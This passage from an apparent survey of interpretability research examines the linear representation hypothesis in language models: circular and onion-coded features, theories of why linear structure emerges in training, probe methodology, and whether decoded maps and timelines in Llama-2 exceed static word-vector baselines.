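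Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything the model might represent between the days. They tested time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Sunday. They confirmed the shift, but for clock times it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by about a minute at most, while an equally large move outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

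Uncertainty about the day did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. Given "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved inwards along one day's spoke rather than around the circle. In ordinary web text, different contexts shifted the activations for all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted this common shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

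These results make the week a weaker counterexample than it first appeared. In the toy models of superposition, five unrelated features shared a plane by pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The seven spokes may likewise be seven one-dimensional features that share a plane, with distance from the center showing how strongly each is present. Word statistics could explain why neighboring days point in similar directions. This description could be consistent with the strong form of the hypothesis, unless the model also calculates with the order of the days around the circle.

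Gupta and colleagues tested only the days of the week, which are also separate items in language. Other curves may be continuous. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, for example, numbers left out of the fit continued the helix smoothly.

### Storing order by size

In all these cases, different values of a feature have different directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that relies on vector length instead. They studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store all their memory of it in a single list of numbers. The networks had to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30.

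The smallest networks stored sequences much as decimal notation stores digits. The number 352 holds three digits at three scales, as 300 + 50 + 2. In the network, each symbol has a direction, and its position in the sequence determines how much of that direction the network adds. The first symbol has the largest scale, so the network can identify it despite the others. The network outputs this symbol, receives it back as the next input, and subtracts it, which exposes the second symbol. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

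They compared three explanations by using each to change symbols in the network's memory. The first is that each position in the sequence has its own subspace, the second is that each pair of adjacent symbols has its own subspace, and the third is that each position has its own scale. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| Numbers in memory | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
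|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion code, because the method also works on large networks that have a separate subspace for each position. The evidence for onion codes in the smallest networks is that this method works while both linear explanations fail. Space is also limited in these networks. Separate directions for 30 symbols in nine positions would require fitting 270 directions into 64 dimensions, but an onion code needs only 30 directions.

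Csordás and colleagues did not test whether transformers learn onion codes. An onion code suits a task in which the network retrieves the symbols in a fixed order, but would be awkward if the network needed the fifth symbol first.

### Whether a wider hypothesis survives

The usual defense of the linear representation hypothesis against circular features is that a circle lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. Engels and colleagues accept this and call their features linear in that sense. Modell and colleagues state a broader hypothesis in which an activation is still a sum, but each feature present contributes a vector from its own subspace. The circle for days of the week needs at least two dimensions, and the number helix needs nine of the 4,096 in GPT-J, so the hypothesis still narrows down where to find these features.

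One could also keep the strong form by counting a circle's two coordinates as separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore propose a test for whether a feature with several dimensions is a single unit. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle is not reducible, because its coordinates depend on each other (if the first is 1, the second must be 0) and are both nonzero at most points. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers used graded scores, and GPT-2's three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups. They found few other features of this kind that they could interpret, and do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

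The wider hypothesis would be false for a feature whose curve bends through most of the activation space, or for features that have to share a subspace. In onion codes, for example, the symbols in the second and third positions are represented along nearly the same directions, so no subspace contains one without the other.

An onion code is still a weighted sum. Changing the middle digit of a three-digit number from 5 to 6 always adds 10, and replacing one symbol with another in a given position similarly adds about the same vector whatever the other symbols are. Constant differences and steering therefore work, but linear probes do not. Comparing a number to a threshold cannot show whether its middle digit is 5, because 352 and 452 both have a 5 there but 402, which lies between them, does not. Onion codes thus fit the claim that activations are sums of feature vectors, but not the claim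 that a dot product can read each feature.

Features could also fail to add up. Sarfati and others tried to reconstruct the model's activations by adding one curve for the average of the numbers to another for their spread. This worked near the point where the two curves met but became less accurate towards the extremes. A defender of the wider hypothesis could reply that average and spread form a single feature with a curved surface. The test from Engels and colleagues might support this, since it measures whether the activations split into independent parts, not whether the properties in the world do. But if researchers can merge any features that fail to add up, the hypothesis becomes hard to refute, and its features may no longer match the properties that an ontology would list.

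The argument that networks contain an ontology does not need the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Its first premise requires identifiable structure, and a circle can show which days are neighbors, which seven perpendicular directions could not. Onion codes are harder for the methods that look for that structure. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear probe and a small non-linear network to read the whole sequence at once from the memory of the 64-number networks. Both failed, although the 64-number networks repeated 97% of the sequences without a mistake.

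## Why linear structure arises in training

Training a model to predict the next token doesn't explicitly require parallel differences between words or a circular arrangement of months, yet researchers find both in many models. Some explanations start from the way a model turns its last vector into probabilities, and others from the statistics of the text. The choice between them matters for the second premise of the ontology argument, that the network built the structure rather than taking it from word statistics.

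### Parallel differences from next-word prediction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of text in which each word corresponds to a list of values for yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and male. Every combination of values has its own word, so the word determines the values. The context before a word settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male. The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the settled ones.

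As in Park and colleagues' derivation, a word's probability is proportional to exp(c · u), where c is the context's vector and u is the word's unembedding vector. Training minimizes cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct word.

Consider the contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that the model has learned the same male-to-female odds in all of them, whichever pair of words we compare. Then, for every such context,

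c · (u(king) − u(queen)) = c · (u(man) − u(woman)),

because both sides equal the same log-odds. If we subtract one gender difference from the other, the result has a dot product of zero with all these context vectors. Within the subspace that the contexts span, the two differences are therefore identical.

The condition holds if the concepts are independent in the text. Real text often violates it, since the odds of a male or female word differ between a sentence about an admiral and one about a nurse. Jiang and colleagues therefore also examine contexts that determine gender. In their simplified text, "king" has a probability of exactly zero in a context that requires a female word. But the model computes probabilities from exponentials, which are never zero, so training can always reduce the error a little more by making the vectors longer.

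Suppose that the context vectors are (1, 1) for male and (−1, 1) for female, and write (a, b) for u(king) − u(queen). The error that remains is roughly

exp(−a − b) + exp(−a + b).

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here, it makes a grow without limit and b shrink towards zero. If the difference starts at (1, 1), b has fallen to about 0.02 by the time a reaches 5. The difference between "man" and "woman" has the same error formula, so even if it started at (1, −1), at right angles to the first difference, it would end up pointing almost exactly along (1, 0).

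Jiang and colleagues prove this convergence for any two distinct, fixed context vectors. They also prove that if training adjusts the context vectors too, starting from perpendicular vectors of equal length, the difference between the contexts comes to point in the same direction as the difference between the words. In simulations with three to seven concepts that depended on one another at random, the word differences for a concept had average cosines of at least 0.97. Such data does not generally meet the constant-odds condition, so gradient descent is the more likely cause of this alignment. In LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages aligned better with matching word differences than with unrelated ones, but less closely than in the simulations.

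The proofs give every context and word its own freely adjustable vector, so they don't involve layers or attention. They also assume that the concepts already organize the text, so they explain why those concepts would become directions but not how a network finds them.

### How parallel the differences become

These proofs predict that differences become perfectly parallel after infinite training, a point real networks rarely reach. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved the whole course of training exactly for a simpler case, a linear network with one hidden layer whose inputs are red or blue squares and circles. They studied the cosine between two differences, red square minus red circle and blue square minus blue circle.

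We can write each class's average activation as a sum of a shape part S, a color part and an interaction part I. The interaction part has one sign for red squares and blue circles, and the opposite sign for the other two classes. The difference among red objects is then 2(S + I), and the difference among blue objects is 2(S − I). If S and I are perpendicular, the cosine is

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν is the squared length of I divided by the squared length of S.

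Yang and colleagues prove that, at the end of training, ν is the geometric mean of the corresponding ratios for the inputs and for the training targets. If both ratios are 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6. If the targets label shape and color separately, their ratio is zero and the differences become perfectly parallel, however entangled the inputs were. Next-token prediction has no such separate labels, so we should expect imperfect alignment.

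The alignment can also be temporary. When the initial weights are very small, the differences become almost parallel and stay that way for a long time before drifting to their final values. Non-linear functions tend to weaken the alignment. Yang and colleagues proved this for two kinds of function in very wide networks, then tested it on a newer model, Gemma 4 E2B, by removing the non-linear function from the feed-forward block just before the activations they measured. The differences became more parallel for all 18 bilingual concepts, such as English to Spanish, and the accuracy of linear probes on new data rose by about one percentage point on average.

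### How often the text states a fact

Some facts appear thousands of times in a model's training data and others only a few times. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this explains why linear maps from subject to object fit some relations and not others. The researchers studied 24 factual relations in GPT-J and in two sizes of OLMo, a model family with public training data. For OLMo, they counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, at eight stages of training on up to two trillion tokens. They judged a map by how often an edit based on it changed the model's answer as intended.

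The success of the edits correlated more strongly with how often subject and object occurred together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). On average, edits worked more than 90% of the time once a relation's pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the one-billion-parameter OLMo. How early in training a relation reached this threshold made no difference. Larger models may need fewer repetitions, although three models are too few to establish this.

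The relationship is strong enough that the quality of the linear map can be used to estimate how common a term is. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression on OLMo to do this, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were correct to within a factor of ten for 65% of objects, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's accuracy and confidence.

A model can answer questions about a relation correctly without having a good linear map for it. The larger OLMo gave the correct constellation for a star 84% of the time, but edits based on the map worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average. All this evidence is correlational, because nobody changed the training data. Frequently mentioned relations may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as in how many possible answers they have. A direct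 test would make a rare relation common in the training text and leave everything else the same.

### Circles and lines from symmetric statistics

Frequency may influence whether linear structure forms, but it does not explain why months form a circle and years a line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from how often words occur near each other. The derivation starts with static embeddings, whose dot products approximate a table of association scores. A score is positive if two words occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative if they do so less often.

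If each of the four seasons has a score of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbors and −1 with the opposite season, the dot products of the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) reproduce every score exactly. These vectors, for winter, spring, summer and autumn, lie on a circle. The circle arises because the score depends only on how far apart two seasons are, a property Karkada and colleagues call *translation symmetry*. They prove that for any evenly spaced cycle with this symmetry, the coordinates of the vectors are sines and cosines of position in the cycle. For months, the strongest sine and cosine pair completes one turn per year and produces the circle, while weaker, faster waves add ripples.

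A sequence with two ends, such as the years of a century, gives an open curve. Its strongest wave changes steadily from one end to the other, so it puts the years in order. A linear probe can recover the year more precisely by adding faster waves in the right proportions, just as a Fourier series builds a straight line out of waves. This is how a linear probe can read a quantity whose values lie on a curve. The same reasoning applies to places, with waves that run across a map.

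Counts from Wikipedia fit the symmetry assumption well for months and years, and the predicted shapes match those in both static embeddings and language models. Even after the researchers deleted all co-occurrences between months from a table of 25,000 words, the resulting vectors still put the months in the right order around a circle. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) The other words supplied the missing information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not.

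### When a network recovers the right variables

The seasonal words all vary with one hidden variable, the time of year. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies when a network will recover the hidden variables behind its data instead of a scrambled version of them.

Let color and shape each have the value 1 or −1. A network could represent them as the pair (color, shape) or as the pair (color, color × shape). Both pairs contain the same information, because multiplying the two entries of the second gives the shape, so the data alone give no reason to prefer either. Predicting the shape requires only one entry of the first pair but the product of both entries of the second. The reverse is true for predicting whether color and shape have the same value.

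If all possible tasks were equally common, the two codes would be equally good on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is no longer true if tasks are more often simple functions of the true variables than complicated ones, and training favors solutions that multiply few variables together. As the number of tasks grows, the simplest representation that serves all of them recovers each true variable, though the order and signs of the variables are arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a yes-or-no version of linear representation. A single task provides no such pressure, because solving it directly is never more complicated than recovering the true variables first, but next-token prediction amounts to many tasks at once.

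The proof requires that the correct output of some tasks is a hidden variable itself, although such tasks may be extremely rare. It also requires the network's bias toward simple solutions to match the kind of simplicity in the tasks. If the architecture is poorly matched, the simplest solution can be a representation that mixes the hidden variables together.

### The gap between the last layer and the middle layers

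The theorems by Jiang and colleagues, like those on the causal inner product, cover only the last layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which probes and steering for sentiment and political perspective worked best in the middle layers, and they list this mismatch as an open problem.

Part of the explanation may be that the theorems and the experiments concern different concepts. The theorems deal with concepts that distinguish one possible next word from another. The political slant of a passage is a property of text the model has already read, and the last layer needs it only to the extent that it affects the next word. This could explain why the last layer does worse, but not why the middle layers represent political slant linearly.

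*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* points out that extending the theorems backwards by applying the unembedding to a middle layer works poorly, because vectors in earlier layers may not line up with the unembedding. Researchers can fit a correction of the form A × activation + b to align them. If the correction turned middle-layer activations exactly into last-layer ones, any concept that can be read from the last layer with a vector g could be read from the middle layer with Aᵀg, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. But researchers fit the correction to reproduce the model's predictions, so this isn't guaranteed for concepts that hardly affect the next word.

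*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) proposes an explanation that would cover every layer. Attention heads copy information from the residual stream through linear maps, so any feature they copy must lie in the same subspace in every context. However, the theorem applies only to features that a linear map can recover, which assumes most of what needs explaining.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a non-linear network in place of the unembedding. In a typical run, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. The probe also succeeded in the runs where the numbers happened to form a circle. A linear output step therefore seems to encourage linear structure, which otherwise arises only in some runs. But this evidence again concerns the output.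 The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers are non-linear, so they could read non-linear codes.

In the deep linear networks that Yang and colleagues solve exactly, alignment rises or falls steadily from the first layer to the last, so their solutions cannot explain a peak in the middle layers either. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that a transformer's intermediate layers can represent grammatical categories in a form that linear probes can separate, but it does not show how training would produce such a network.

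### Whether a mirror of text represents the world

If the geometry of activations mirrors the statistics of text, and those statistics mirror the world, this can be taken as support for the claim that networks represent the world. The seasons affect what people do and therefore what they write, which produces the circle of months. A historian may likewise learn about ancient Rome entirely from texts and still know about Rome. The deletion experiment strengthens this argument. If the circle recorded only which month names appear side by side, removing those pairs should have destroyed it. It survived because the time of year, which is a feature of the world, affects many other words. The theorem from Zhang and colleagues also shows that, under its conditions, the simplest way to solve many prediction tasks is to recover the hidden causes of the data.

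The opposite answer is that the text alone explains the geometry. We can predict the circle from word statistics without knowing anything about the seasons. Where the text and the world differ, the geometry seems to follow the text. Arcturus belongs to the constellation Boötes as definitely as Paris is the capital of France, but people write about capitals far more often, and frequency predicts a good linear map. GPT-2 spaces recent years more widely than early ones, although they are equally long. If chemists who believed in phlogiston had written the entire training text, phlogiston would be among the variables that generated it, and a network that recovered those variables perfectly would contain the chemists' ontology.

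The network can still represent the seasons even if the circle originates in word statistics, because information learned indirectly can be useful and an ontology can contain mistakes. The statistical origin is a greater problem for the second premise, because the network did not have to build a structure that was already present in a table of word counts. Support for that premise has to come from structure that the table lacks. Karkada and colleagues report a small example. A static embedding has only one vector for "May", which mixes the month with the verb. When a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, a language model's representations of the months become more circular from one layer to the next.

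## Whether decoding a fact shows that the network represents it: the case of place and time

Word statistics alone can arrange the months in a circle, so finding that circle in a language model does not show that the model built it. The same doubt applies to Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world and timeline of history, two of the best-known structures decoded from language models. Here we can measure how much the network adds, because Barenholtz ran the same analysis on static embeddings, without passing the names through a network.

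### How to train and score a linear probe

To fit a linear probe for latitude, we set some of the places aside as a test set. On the rest, we look for the weights that minimize

(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared weights).

This method is called ridge regression. The second term discourages the large weights that a probe would need to fit the quirks of individual places. If the rows of a matrix A are the activations and Y contains the true values, the best weights are (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by testing how well each training place could be predicted from all the others.

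We then apply these weights to the test places. The usual score is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

Suppose four test places have latitudes of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Predicting the average, 25, for every place gives an R² of 0. Predictions of 15, 20, 30 and 35 have squared errors that add up to 50, compared with 500 for the average, so R² is 0.9. Predicting the four latitudes in reverse order gives an R² of −3.

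The test places are new to the probe, but they usually belong to groups that appeared in its training data. A probe trained on Lyon and Marseille can place Toulouse fairly well even if the activation indicates only that Toulouse is French.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with parts of speech. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these random tags in training, so a probe can predict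 them in new sentences only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined *selectivity* as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| non-linear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| non-linear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

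All four probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large non-linear one could learn nearly any labels. In company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", it also often mistagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe rarely did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the non-linear probe found separate signs of plurality and of being a proper noun, and combined them itself. A flexible probe can thus add categories that the network may not have.

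Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. A linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Perhaps the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which is a good clue to its part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so memorizing each word's tag is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, which penalizes complicated probes.

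Neither method shows where the information in the activations came from. Hewitt and Liang also trained a linear probe on a network that passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through untrained layers, and the probe reached 96.3% accuracy. ELMo's trained layers therefore contributed little to the accuracy, even though the probe on ELMo was fairly selective.

### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known positions in space or time. They ran each name through the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and fitted probes to the residual stream at the name's last token. The table gives the probes' R² on test names, for a layer 60% of the way through each model.

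| Names | Number | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| news headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

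Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Non-linear probes with 256 hidden neurons never raised R² by more than 0.02, so a weighted sum recovers position about as well as a small network does. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores considerably. About a quarter of the names in the world list included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", which revealed part of the answer.

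To test whether the map was only a set of country labels, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than its own predicted position was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is random. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the rest, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model contains relative positions and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of labels, some broader than a country, could produce the same result. When they left out a century of historical figures, the error hardly changed (0.115 to 0.119).

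Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and whose activations tracked the location or date of many kinds of things. Nobody trained these neurons to predict locations or dates, so their responses cannot come from the probe's training. In the smallest model, fixing one such neuron's activation at different values changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book.

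Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that language models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They suspect that a model represents each place as a mixture of nearby reference points, at several scales.

### The same probes on word vectors

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) found only limited geographic information in earlier language models, with more in the larger ones. According to Barenholtz, those models predicted city coordinates no better than word2vec. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the weak result to the size of the models, which had at most 345 million parameters, but they did not try static embeddings on their own lists.

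Barenholtz did this for the world places and the historical figures, using the same test names and kind of probe. The simplest baseline represents a name by the average of its words' vectors. Its R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the embedding.

Averaging cannot distinguish two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has one vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the articles linked with it. 89% of the places and 63% of the figures have a Wikipedia2Vec vector, and the next table compares all the representations on the test names that have one.

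| | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
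| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² for places, and their R² for year of death is close enough to Llama-2's that the difference could be due to chance.

To see what a probe could be using, Barenholtz looked for ordinary words whose GloVe vectors were most similar to those of place names in one part of the world. Names of places further east were more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places further west to American universities such as "purdue". "Dengue", a tropical disease, was among the words associated with the south. A weighted sum of many such associations can approximate a coordinate, even though none of the words specifies one.

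The waves that Karkada and colleagues derived from word statistics explain why this works and how precise such a probe can be. Under their symmetry assumption, doubling the number of waves eventually halves the bound on the squared error for a timeline. Halving the bound for a map takes four times as many waves, because a map has two dimensions.

The network and the word vectors also share much of the information that the probes use. Barenholtz fitted a linear map from static embeddings to Llama-2's activations and subtracted the map's predictions from the activations. This removed at most a third of the variation in the activations, but the probes' R² for places fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation along random directions had almost no effect.

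The baseline of averaged word vectors also applies to pain and emotion. One study had reported a direction for pain in 25 language models, and another had reported directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Averaged word vectors also distinguished descriptions of pain from control sentences, though less well than the language models did. They were also tested on stories by another language model, which had been instructed not to name the character's emotion. The word vectors picked the correct emotion from twelve options in 41% to 51% of cases, compared with 8% for guessing.

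### What the network adds to the word vectors

Most of the variation in latitude and longitude is between countries. Barenholtz calculated that guessing the average position of a place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting when a person died from the century alone would give an R² of almost exactly 1. A network could therefore score higher than Llama-2 from accurate country and century labels alone. Barenholtz concludes that Llama-2's lead over the word vectors comes mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century.

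This conclusion is sound for R², but Llama-2 contains more geography than R² shows. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. A probe fitted to the whole world improves its fit mostly by separating countries, and little by ordering the places inside them. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that was linearly predictable from a place's country and fitted a new probe, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the word vectors could predict beyond the country, these figures fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. So much of Llama-2's local geography is missing from averaged word vectors, though the stronger entity vectors might account for more of it. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² of 0.80 to 0.86 within the United States also suggests local detail,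 but Barenholtz did not run the baseline on that list, and labels for individual states could explain much of the score.

Results are worse when probes are tested on continents left out of their training data. With each of five continents left out in turn, every representation did worse than a constant guess at the average position. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median longitude error for places in the Americas was over 150 degrees. If Llama-2 had a straight axis for longitude, a probe fitted to the other continents should have found it. Llama-2 could still have a curved map. If coordinates are built from waves, as in Karkada and colleagues' theory, a probe can combine the waves into a straight line across four continents and still be badly wrong on the fifth.

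The evidence for a timeline is stronger. When each of five periods was left out of the training data in turn, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for all the static vectors. These overall scores depend heavily on the earliest and latest periods, where the probe has to extrapolate beyond its training dates. For people who died between 1600 and 1814, a gap with training data on both sides, Llama-2's median error was 97 years, about the same as its 101 years when no period was left out. The probe could not have done this if the network represented centuries only as unconnected labels. But GloVe's error in the same gap was 183 years, also close to its usual 174, so word statistics also contain the order of the centuries, though less precisely.

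### Objections to the baseline

The entity vectors have an advantage over Llama-2 because Barenholtz supplied the right article for each name, whereas Llama-2 receives only the tokens and has to work out which place or person they refer to. Averaging Llama-2's token embeddings over each name gives an R² of only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, so most of its improvement happens inside the network. Barenholtz accepts this point and treats the entity vectors as proof that fixed associations can be enough once the referent is known, not as a fair competitor. The entity vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the lists.

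This objection gives premise 2 some support, but mainly for one part of an ontology. A table of word vectors does not turn a string of tokens into a particular individual with that individual's associations. This step concerns which objects the network distinguishes more than how it relates them in space.

Llama-2 is also more precise. Its median error is 758 km, slightly more than the distance from Paris to Marseille, while that of the entity vectors is 2,448 km, roughly the distance from Paris to Moscow. Median errors can differ even when R² is similar. Pythia's median error is half that of the entity vectors, but their R² for places is nearly the same. R² is based on squared errors, which give large errors more weight, so Pythia must make some very bad predictions along with its many good ones, perhaps for names it connects with the wrong place. Still, Llama-2's greater precision could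 come from richer word associations, since it learned from far more text than the static embeddings and takes context into account.

Defenders can also cite evidence other than decoding, including the work on single neurons and an editing experiment. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) edited the location that a probe read from the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Editing it away from the truth cut the model's accuracy at naming a city's country to almost zero, although editing it towards the truth added less than 0.2 percentage points. Barenholtz's baseline does not address such results. But they bear on premise 3, that the network uses the structure, and a network could make full use of a map that it had taken from word statistics.

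### When the decoder does the tracking

Static embeddings are a baseline for what the activations contain. A control in Liu's *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (November 2026) shows how much a decoder more powerful than a linear probe can contribute. It uses short stories in which four people move between six rooms and carry three objects. If Mary picks up the milk in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the milk is in the garden, although the last sentence does not mention the milk.

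Liu recorded the activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each sentence of a story. A small network used these activations to score the possible changes in where people were and who held which object. The decoder then found the most likely sequence of changes over the whole story and applied a fixed rule that an object is wherever its holder is, and stays where it is when nobody holds it. This gave the correct location of the objects 98.1% of the time.

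Liu then replaced the activations with the input embeddings of the current sentence, which contain nothing from earlier in the story, and the decoder was 98.5% accurate. The embeddings of "Mary went to the garden" contain what has just happened, and the decoder can keep track of everything else, so its success does not show that Qwen2.5-7B keeps a record of where the objects are. A linear probe that Liu trained to read the objects' locations directly from one activation at a time was 42.0% accurate.

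### What a decoding result needs to support premise 2

The probe must be too simple to produce the answers itself. Training it on random labels tests whether it can memorize them, and running it on the network's input tests whether it can compute them. Liu's decoder fails the second test. A linear probe on a single activation usually comes closer to passing both, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe still learned 71% of the random tags.

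The network must then do better than the best available word statistics on the same items. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control. Some controls are too weak. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, compares its probes with versions trained on shuffled labels, with activations compressed to 64 numbers by random weights, and with a classifier that uses only strings of three to five characters from the text. The character-string classifier is a much weaker baseline than static embeddings, which are likely to give "ski" and "snow" similar vectors even though the words share no three-letter string.

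To count as having a map, the network should also order places within a group better than the baseline does, or correctly place groups that were missing from the probe's training. Sorting places into countries more accurately is not enough, because the probe may still supply the relations between countries. Llama-2 meets the first condition against averaged word vectors. On the second, it fails for continents and partly succeeds for historical periods. Li and colleagues count a world model as learned only if an equally simple function of the input could not supply it, and they say more work is needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's result qualifies.

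Barenholtz suggests separating the facts from the words by using items whose location or date differs from what their names and the surrounding words imply. For example, we could compare "Anna left Lima for Oslo" with "Anna left Oslo for Lima". These contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical and no probe on those vectors can tell where Anna is now. Adding sentences like "Anna reached Oslo from Lima" would prevent a probe from succeeding by picking the last city named. If a linear probe on the activations could still place Anna correctly, including in cities left out of the probe's training data, the network must have combined the words into a fact about her location.

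## Whether the network uses what a probe can read

Even if a linear probe could always read from a language model's activations that Anna is now in Oslo, this would not establish the third premise of the ontology argument, that the network uses such information in its computation.

### Conditions for representation

A tree's rings carry information about its age, but no process in the tree depends on the number of rings. Philosophers of cognitive science have therefore asked what a state needs, besides carrying information, to count as a representation. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns each of three widely held conditions from this literature into a test on a network's activations.

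The information condition requires that the activations carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property on new inputs satisfies it.

The use condition requires that the network use this information to perform its task. To test this, we remove the information and check that the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "the man with the children", a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the model uses a record of whether the subject is singular, removing that record should bring both probabilities towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the intervention must have damaged something else. Harding therefore also requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same readings before and after the intervention.

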